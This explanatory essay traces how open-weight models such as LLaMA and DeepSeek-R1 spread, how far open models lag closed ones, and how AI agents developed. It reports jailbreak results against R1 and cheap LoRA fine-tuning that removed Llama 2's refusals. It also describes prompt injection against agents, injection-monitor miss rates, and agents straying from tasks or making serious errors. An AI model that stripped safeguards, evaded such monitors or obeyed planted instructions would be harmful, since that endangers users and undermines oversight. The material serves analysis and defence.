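On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. As a middle way between an API and a free download, it offered the weights only to approved researchers. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said the company would consider each application from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories individually, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta lost control over who had the weights a week after the announcement.

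LLaMA attracted attention partly because it was small. Meta trained the version with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens and the two largest on 1.4 trillion, a lot of text for models of their size. Training a small model for longer costs the developer more up front, but the model is then cheaper to run than a larger one. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2023) quoted a claim from Meta's paper that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor.

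### From research licence to laptop

| Date | Days since announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | 0 | Meta announces LLaMA for approved researchers |
| 3 March | 7 | Someone posts a download link on 4chan |
| 10 March | 14 | Georgi Gerganov publishes llama.cpp, which runs LLaMA on a laptop |
| 13 March | 17 | Stanford researchers announce Alpaca, a tuned version |
| 21 March | 25 | Stanford closes Alpaca's public demo |
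| 6 June | 102 | Two US senators write to Meta about the leak |
| 18 July | 144 | Meta releases Llama 2, with commercial use allowed |

A torrent of LLaMA appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub. Meta stood by its release strategy and sent takedown requests, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. At least one copy on GitHub went offline, but the torrents stayed up.

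Willison later recalled that Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, had written that he "hacked" llama.cpp together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly. It did work, and in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the smallest LLaMA on his laptop the same night and the 13-billion-parameter version the next morning. He had expected to wait a few more years to run a GPT-3-class model on his own hardware.

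Over the next three days, other people got the smallest version running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and on a Pixel 6 phone. The Raspberry Pi took ten seconds per token, so a 100-token answer would have taken about 17 minutes. The Pixel 6 took 26 seconds per token. A day later, Willison added in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that an older Pixel 5 had reached one second per token.

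### Storing weights at lower precision

Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA needs about 26 gigabytes of memory. Few laptops in 2023 had that much to spare. Gerganov's program used 4-bit quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of 16 levels.

The program divides the weights into small blocks and stores one ordinary number, the scale *s*, for each block. It replaces each weight *w* with *q*, the whole number from −8 to 7 closest to *w*/*s*, and uses *s* × *q* in later calculations. If *s* is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 and used as 0.2. Many of these rounding errors cancel when the network adds up thousands of products, so the model usually gets only slightly worse.

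According to Willison, this cut the 7-billion-parameter version to 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion-parameter version to just under 8. It also made the model faster, because the computer reads all the weights from memory for every token it produces.

### Training on another model's outputs

LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. On 13 March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford published *Alpaca*, which describes how they trained the 7-billion-parameter version to do so. OpenAI had paid people to write and rank answers for InstructGPT. The Stanford group instead used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples of instructions with answers, and trained LLaMA to reproduce the answers.

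This technique is called distillation. If *x* is an instruction and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to minimise −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁). The student learns to give a high probability to each token the teacher wrote, given the instruction and the tokens before it. The student's developer needs only the teacher's text, which any API customer can buy. Futurism reports that the Stanford group spent less than $500 on OpenAI's API and less than $100 on the rest of the work.

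Taori and colleagues found Alpaca "qualitatively similar" to text-davinci-003. Five of them compared single answers from the two models blind, preferring Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. Single answers to everyday requests are weak evidence of how much a model knows, and Alpaca's false statements became a problem once the public could try it. Stanford closed the demo after eight days, and The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the researchers citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. The code stayed public, so anyone with the leaked weights could make another Alpaca.

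In posts quoted by The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, argued that Alpaca showed that any company offering wide API access lets competitors nearly clone its model without collecting their own tuning data. If a court stopped them from selling the clone, he expected it to turn up on BitTorrent. But Alpaca's knowledge came mainly from Meta's original training, which cost far more than $600. The Stanford group had copied only OpenAI's tuning, which took a small fraction of the computation.

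### Retraining a small part of the model

The Stanford group adjusted all 7 billion weights on eight data-centre processors. Within days, hobbyists used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method Microsoft researchers had published in 2021, to get similar results on one gaming graphics card.

A language model consists largely of tables of weights called matrices. LoRA leaves the original matrix *W* unchanged and adds a learned correction *BA*, the product of two smaller matrices. A typical matrix in the smallest LLaMA has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they have 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The training software keeps several extra numbers in memory for every weight it adjusts, so adjusting fewer weights saves a great deal of memory. People could also share the correction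 as a small file without passing on Meta's weights.

By 18 March Replicate, a company that hosts models, was listing projects built on LLaMA and comparing the activity to Stable Diffusion's first weeks. LLaMA's licence barred any of those projects from becoming a commercial product. Willison had predicted that LLaMA would remain mostly a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed the licence, and Meta did so with Llama 2. Companies could now build on the model for free, but those that already had more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission.

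### DeepSeek-R1 follows o1

LLaMA let people cheaply run and modify a model roughly as capable as GPT-3, which was by then almost three years old. DeepSeek-R1 spread a much newer ability, writing out reasoning steps before answering. OpenAI had released its first such "reasoning model", o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts, but it gave few details and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

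DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. Users could read R1's full reasoning, and the licence allowed almost any use of the weights, including distillation.

R1 was better than o1-preview, so the 130 days between their releases aren't an exact measure of how long it took to match o1-preview. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, o1-preview scored 134.6 and the full o1 scored 140.6. R1 scored 139.3 in a slightly later edition, with an uncertainty range that includes o1's score. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December, so by that comparison R1 was 46 days behind.

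DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described the training in enough detail for others to imitate it. The company began with DeepSeek-V3, a language model it had released in December, and gave it problems whose answers software could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers. Each answer received a reward *r*, and training used the advantage

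*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage it. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Rare successes therefore count for more than common ones. If every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

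DeepSeek first did this without showing the model any worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, the company added a few thousand readable examples at the start and further rounds of training. R1 reached 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1.

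DeepSeek then used about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, to train six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. One with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the AIME. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning scored only 47.0%. This is much better evidence for distillation than Alpaca's blind comparison, because mathematics answers are graded as right or wrong, regardless of how confident they sound.

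OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said it had not done so intentionally, though the web pages in V3's training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

### How quickly others used R1

DeepSeek published neither its training data nor its training code. On 28 January Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, announced a project to rebuild both. Microsoft offered R1 to its cloud customers on 29 January, nine days after the release. On 18 February the search company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions that R1 refused or answered by repeating the Chinese government's position.

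By 31 January, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had already tested R1 with 50 harmful requests, using an automated method for getting around safeguards. R1 complied with all 50. DeepSeek's January paper contained almost no safety results, but the version published in *Nature* in September included a longer safety assessment.

The US government took longer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, 253 days after R1's release. CAISI had only been given its present name and role in June, which may explain some of the wait. The evaluation also covered DeepSeek's V3.1, released 40 days before the evaluation was published.

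CAISI found that the May version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Agents built on that version were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. The Commerce Department had an interest in the result and presented it as proof of American leadership, but anyone can download the same R1 weights and repeat the tests.

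### Measuring replication lag

One model's lag can vary from 46 to 130 days depending on the comparison, so Epoch AI averages over many models. Its index uses benchmark scores to estimate each model's ability, *C*, and each benchmark's difficulty, *D*. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as *C* − *D* increases, so Epoch can compare models that took different tests. On the index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

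For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI tracked the best closed and best open scores over time and measured how long open models took to match closed ones. Open models were 3.5 months behind on average from January 2023, which Epoch AI rounds to three in its headline. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Llama 3.1-405B caught up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet within five weeks in the summer of 2024. Epoch AI found no measurable gap for the next 51 days, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

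The newer estimate puts open models an average of four months behind the best model in the world between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To test this, it repeatedly resamples the benchmark scores and recalculates the index. The open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI requires the open model's own score to be higher, the lag is six months.

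Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how the stricter rule works. It scored 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so Kimi was five months behind at release. The lag then grew to just over six months by 28 May because no open model in the table had a higher score. DeepSeek had released V4-Pro in the meantime, but Epoch AI did not yet have enough results to score it.

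The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government, has estimated the lag on cybersecurity tasks alone.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| The same, with the stricter rule | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
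| Open and closed models on cyber tasks, UK AISI | Not a fixed period | 4 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, Epoch AI | From 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind. Four months is well within the interval for the earlier estimate, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates. The figure for Chinese models does not measure how far open models lag, since some Chinese models are closed and some of the best open models before 2025 were American.

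All these measures are less reliable if developers tune their models to public tests. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to perform worse on benchmarks whose questions are private, and thinks their developers may be working harder to raise public scores. If so, the true lag is longer than four months. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, which makes the measured lag too short. But a company that hosts an open model may run it badly, so testing the model through that company can understate what the weights can do and make the lag look too long.

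We also can't use the average to predict when an open model will match today's best closed one, because it measures the age of closed models that open models have already matched. Many users don't need the best model anyway. An open model that can reliably tidy up spreadsheets or write phishing emails remains useful for those tasks however much the best models improve.

### Who downloads open models

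*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face and found that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones, with 17.1% of downloads against 15.8% in the year to August 2025. Much of the rest went to models from individuals and informal groups, many of whom publish modified versions of larger companies' models. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

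Meta had counted a billion downloads of its Llama models by March 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of users, because automated systems often download the same model every time they start, and a single download by a hosting company can serve millions of people.

### Testing a model that anyone can download

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate's subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023. They asked what risk assessment Meta had done before giving researchers the weights, how many people it had approved and why it hadn't offered access through an API. They argued that Meta should have expected the leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). They were probably right, since many people had the files and any of them could easily pass them on.

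The evidence of harm in the senators' letter was weaker. After three months, they could cite people using LLaMA to improve their Tinder conversations, and false and troubling answers from Alpaca. They also complained that LLaMA would write a letter begging for money in the name of a fake son, which ChatGPT refused to do. But they acknowledged that people had used ChatGPT for malware, phishing and fraud, so keeping a model closed had not prevented misuse either.

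The best argument for openness is that it lets more people look for faults. Anyone can test R1 for as long as they like and train it further, which ARC could not do with GPT-4. As with GPT-2, they can also examine its internals and repeat one another's experiments. The researchers at Cisco did not need DeepSeek's permission and could publish an unflattering result without risking their access. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, said of an earlier model that she expected researchers to "pull it apart" to find its flaws, IEEE Spectrum reported. Meta similarly argued for LLaMA's release on the grounds that researchers without access can't do much about bias, toxic output or invented facts.

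The senators accepted much of this, writing that open models let a larger community find and fix vulnerabilities, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition. But experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI just as Congress was considering how to regulate the field. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst quoted in R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, said open source made an easy target because officials find it hard to control and some closed competitors would like it to disappear. Three weeks before the letter, OpenAI's chief executive had told the same subcommittee that AI needed a new regulator. Open models also give people an alternative when an API's owner raises prices, withdraws a model or blocks their country.

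The main argument against open weights is that outsiders usually can't test a model until its weights are public, which is too late to act on the worst findings. If the Cisco team had found that R1 could design a dangerous virus, it could have warned people, but DeepSeek could not have withdrawn the model. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, comparing the spread of poorly understood models to rolling dice until someone finds "a genuinely dangerous feature". Clark had a commercial interest too, since Anthropic sells closed models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

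Safeguards offer little protection against someone who has the weights. Meta had put far more work into Llama 2's safeguards than into LLaMA's, but Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used the cheap retraining method described above to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. They spent less than $200 and used one graphics processor. Afterwards, the model refused only about 1% of the requests in two standard tests.

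Restricted access like Meta's can combine the disadvantages of open and closed release. After LLaMA leaked, law-abiding researchers still had to apply for access and wait, while others could download the model by torrent. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was still fairly closed to the general public but open to "every malicious actor that seeks it out".

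The importance of timing depends on what the model can do. If a model writes mediocre spam, having thousands of unpaid testers is probably worth more than being able to recall it. But a single user of a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon could do more harm than all the testers could prevent. LLaMA was clearly closer to the spam writer. Tests of closed models can give some warning about later open ones. The estimates above suggest that after evaluators find a dangerous ability in a new closed model, defenders have roughly four to seven months before people can download a model with the same ability. This also limits what a developer can gain by delaying a release for longer than its lead.

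An open model's developer can also do worst-case testing before it publishes the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, which it released on 5 August 2025. It trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might, and found that they still performed worse than its closed model o3. This test is much more relevant than counting refusals. But OpenAI could try only the training methods it knew in 2025, and people can apply better ones to the same weights for as long as copies exist.

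## Agents: from Auto-GPT to coding assistants and computer use

Building an agent around an existing language model requires no new training, so agents reached the public within months of the research that described them. About two more years passed before an agent had even a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

| Date | Event | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
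| October 2022 | ReAct paper | Researchers who copied the method |
| 30 March 2023 | Auto-GPT | Programmers with an OpenAI API account |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude's computer use | Developers, in a public beta |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator | ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code | Developers, in a limited preview |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Paying subscribers, but not yet in most of Europe |
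| Early 2026 | OpenClaw becomes widely known | Anyone willing to install it |

### The loop, step by step

An agent's software starts by sending the model a goal and a list of tools. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but its website charges customers who spend exactly £50. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix this and lets it search files, edit them and run commands. The task might go like this:

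1. The model writes a request to search the code for "delivery". The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input.
2. The model asks to open one of the files. It contains the rule `total > 50`, which excludes an order of exactly £50.
3. The model requests an edit to `total >= 50`, and the software makes it.
4. The model asks to run the shop's automatic tests. One fails, and the error message names a different file.
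5. The model opens that file, finds a second copy of the old rule and requests the same edit.
6. The tests pass. The model writes a summary for the programmer instead of requesting another tool, and the loop ends.

Because the software carries out each request, it can refuse one or ask the programmer's permission first. A chatbot could have suggested the first edit, but it would not have found the second copy of the rule without running the tests.

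### From a paper to Auto-GPT

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop a simple mathematical form. At step *t*, the model chooses its next action, *aₜ*, based on the context *cₜ* = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *oₜ*₋₁, *aₜ*₋₁, *oₜ*), which lists every observation *o* and action *a* so far. Other researchers had already built systems like this, but *ReAct* also let the model write "thoughts", which become part of the context without changing anything in the outside world. In the shop example, a useful thought might be that the same rule could appear elsewhere.

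The ReAct paper tested the idea on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, by showing it a few worked examples and letting it search Wikipedia. On questions that required several articles, ReAct got 27.4% right, compared with 29.4% when PaLM reasoned without tools. ReAct did better at checking factual claims, scoring 60.9% against 56.3%. The paper also examined 50 wrong answers from each method. Made-up facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, some of which came from repeating the same thought and action.

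In a text game about household chores, ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points above that of systems trained specially for such tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the thoughts ReAct has the model write contributed little, and that the model did well because the worked examples in its prompt closely resembled the tasks. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could hurt performance. These results are a good reason to doubt that the thoughts explain ReAct's success, but they matter less for later agents, because developers began training models to use tools instead of relying on a few examples.

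Toran Bruce Richards, a software developer in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, less than six months after the ReAct paper. The agent ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 16 days earlier. At about the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, built a simpler agent called BabyAGI (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). His first version could only plan tasks, but other programmers soon added the ability to carry them out. People posted videos of agents looking for sales leads and debugging software.

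Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was an unexpectedly large bill, because the software kept calling OpenAI's API in a loop. The investor Nathan Benaich thought a lot would depend on how robust the agents were once many people gave them unusual tasks.

### Why long tasks failed

If a task takes *n* steps and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*, so even a small error rate per step makes a long enough task likely to fail.

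| Success per step | 10-step task | 50-step task | 100-step task | Length at which half of tasks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps |

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right can look impressive in a short demonstration and still fail almost every 50-step task. Cutting its error rate to a tenth lets it handle tasks roughly ten times as long, so an agent can become useful without any change to its loop.

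The steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent that keeps repeating itself, as ReAct sometimes did, will also fail every later step. But an agent can recover if it notices its mistakes. If it makes an error on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five of those errors, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of finishing a 50-step task rises from 8% to 61%. Coding suits agents well partly because tests and error messages reveal many mistakes immediately, whereas booking the wrong hotel produces no error message.

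### How quickly the tasks grew longer

SWE-bench Verified uses software projects' own tests to measure whether an agent can fix real bugs in them. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reported that an update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months after the previous version, raised the model's score from 33.4% to 49.0%.

Later scores are harder to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that some of the benchmark's problems were in leading models' training data. Faulty tests make scores too low and training on the problems makes them too high, so a difference of a few points between two recent models means little.

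METR instead measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to estimate how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Most of the figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Anthropic reported the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May.

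| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, limited | At least 16 hours |

Auto-GPT ran on GPT-4, and Anthropic released Claude Code together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, grew 17-fold in the 23 months between those two models. That explains much of why Auto-GPT stayed a curiosity while Claude Code became a working tool. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since the series began in 2019. Later estimates from UK AISI and Anthropic are closer to four months.

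An agent fails about half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, so a firm that needs near-certain results can hand over only much shorter tasks. If an agent's risk of failure were the same in every minute, then by the formula above it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks 1/69 as long as its 50% horizon, or about ten minutes for a 12-hour horizon. This is only a rough guide, because real agents don't fail at a constant rate.

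METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because when an agent completes most of the longest tasks, there is little evidence of where it would start to fail. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Its tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much office work.

### Tools that already existed

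Better models made agents useful, and existing software gave them tools to use. Programmers have long controlled computers through the terminal, a window that takes typed commands and returns text. This suits language models, which read and write text. Anthropic announced Claude Code on 24 February 2025, in a post that TestingCatalog reproduced. The agent works in the terminal, where it can search and edit code, run tests and send changes to GitHub. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, it had "already become indispensable for our team", so Anthropic was using it before the release, though the company did not say for how long.

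Many other programs have no text commands, but people can operate nearly all of them with a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains how Claude uses programs the same way. Software sends the model a screenshot, the model counts how many pixels the cursor must move, and the software moves the cursor and clicks. Anthropic trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly it learned to use others.

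*Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) noted that developers who wanted to try this had to provide the computer themselves. OpenAI removed that step three months later by running Operator's browser on its own machines. Operator could use ordinary websites without a special connection to them, a benefit that OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) emphasises. It therefore didn't need the website owners' help or agreement.

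Working through the screen was slow and unreliable at first. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, Claude scored 14.9%, compared with 70–75% for people. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording, losing the footage, and in another left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Operator often misread long strings such as passwords because it read them off the screen instead of copying and pasting. ChatGPT agent could choose between a visual browser, a faster text-only browser, a terminal and direct connections to services such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025).

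Connecting agents directly to services used to require a separate connector for each pair, so 30 agents and 100 services would need 3,000 connectors. With a shared standard, each agent and each service needs only one, or 130 in total. Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. By the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* supported it, though many companies still promoted their own connectors. OpenAI's business customers can also use MCP to connect ChatGPT to their own systems, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page.

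With open-source software, developers did not have to write the loop themselves. In 2023 many used LangChain, a free toolkit for linking model requests in sequence. The code around the model is public for seven of the 30 agents in the Index, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can connect to their messages and files, drew a lot of attention in early 2026, as did MoltBook, a forum where agents post.

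Most of the companies in the Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families instead of training their own models. When one of those families improves, many agents improve with it, and their makers only need to change a setting and check the results. An outage or a new safety fault in one family can also affect many products at once.

### How much work people hand over

McKinsey, a consulting firm, surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025 and found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), it reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion had gone beyond trials and were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that saw any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. The 40% can't be compared with the earlier 62%, which included smaller firms and firms that were only experimenting. McKinsey sells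 advice on adopting AI, so it has a financial interest in the subject.

Appel and colleagues found that users of Anthropic's chat app handed over a complete task, with little discussion, in 27% of conversations around the end of 2024 and in 39% by August 2025. The share of conversations about writing new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share about fixing errors fell from 16.1% to 13.3%.

The rise in delegation could reflect better models, which leave users less to correct, or growing trust among users, who check less. The records don't show what users did with the results, so they can't be used to separate these explanations. They also cover chats, and someone who gives a coding agent an afternoon's work may be delegating far more. Delegation also doesn't simply increase with experience. After adjusting for differences in the kinds of task, Appel and colleagues found that people in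 countries with heavy Claude use delegated less than people elsewhere.

Evidence from software development suggests that AI can increase activity much more than finished products. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

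One explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. Suppose coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing changes and dealing with users. If developers write code 2.8 times as fast and everything else stays the same, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77%, of the time it used to. That allows 30% more releases, the same increase the economists found. But the 36% is an assumption, and other explanations also fit. Agents may write longer code for the same result, or make it easy to start projects that nobody finishes.

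It is harder to explain by slow reviewing why downloads didn't increase. Many of the additional releases may have been software few people wanted, or users may have only limited time for new software. Faster coding may still be worth paying for at a single firm, especially if it needs the software for its own use.

### Prompt injection, a known weakness

Agents that read web pages and emails are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in that material and the model follows them as if they came from the user. This is possible because the agent's loop puts the user's goal and the tools' results into the same input, and the model has no completely reliable way to distinguish instructions from text it is only supposed to read. A chatbot might give a wrong answer, but an agent with access to someone's mailbox could send its contents to the attacker.

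Developers knew about prompt injection when they released their agents. Anthropic warned of it when it launched Claude's computer use and told developers using the feature to take precautions. Willison wrote that Claude's computer use had fallen to such an attack "at the first hurdle" before Operator came out.

OpenAI tested its Operator agent on 31 attacks that had each fooled an older version of the model. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that 62% succeeded with no defences, 47% with prompting alone and 23% (about seven attacks) against the final model. OpenAI considered only one of these remaining attacks truly concerning, and it was caught by a separate monitor that watches the screen and pauses the agent when it detects a suspected attack.

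The monitor missed one of 77 attacks collected from red-teaming sessions. It had been catching 79% until one session revealed new tricks, and OpenAI raised the figure to 99% within a day. The quick repair is encouraging, but the earlier figure shows that a monitor can miss about a fifth of attacks until someone discovers the gap. The monitor also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. If such errors occur at random, a task spanning 50 screens has about a 15% chance of at least one needless interruption.

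ChatGPT agent replaced Operator in July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares it with two versions of Operator, one built on GPT-4o and one on the newer o3.

| Attack | Resisted by ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 | Operator with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
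| Stealing data the agent must first fetch | 67% | 75% | 58% |

The new agent was better than the o3 version at ignoring stray instructions but worse at protecting data, and it had access to more data. OpenAI said at launch that the agent's wider range of tools and users raised its overall risk. Operator had started with subscribers to the most expensive consumer plan in one country, whereas ChatGPT agent was also available to Plus and Team subscribers.

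OpenAI added protections that work even if the model is fooled. It turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, limited what the terminal could send and receive, and made users watch while the agent worked on sensitive sites such as email. The agent also asks for confirmation before important actions. In OpenAI's tests, it asked before every payment, but before only 91% of all actions that needed confirmation. Confirmations also help against ordinary mistakes. Before OpenAI added safeguards, Operator made 13 errors in 100 everyday tasks, five of them hard to undo or potentially serious, including a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

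Anthropic argued that releasing computer use early was safer than waiting, because its models were not yet capable enough to need its stricter safeguards and it could learn about the problems before the stakes rose. This is a good argument for a small first release. It weakens each time a developer gives agents more users and more access while the problems remain, because doing so also raises the stakes.

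Since then, OpenAI has trained automated attackers to find new injections in its ChatGPT Atlas browser before criminals do (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers the results OpenAI reported in August 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its newer models. Instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 3.77% of attempts, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly by a user. Operator's 23% came from a different test, so these figures don't show how much the defences have improved. They also don't measure the chance of a real breach, partly because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 54% of the time.

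### What developers published about safety

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025) found that developers published a lot about what their agents could do but little about safety. The second edition, which covers fewer agents in more depth, shows that this had changed little by the end of 2025.

| Safety information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
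| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Large AI companies generally published more than the firms that build on their models. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight of the Index's safety categories, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had information in only one.

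Perplexity's Comet browser carries out tasks with little supervision, but few tests of it had been published. Researchers found no safety evaluation of the agent and no sign of outside testing, although Perplexity had published research on prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to attack Comet, including placing text on web pages that it could treat as commands.

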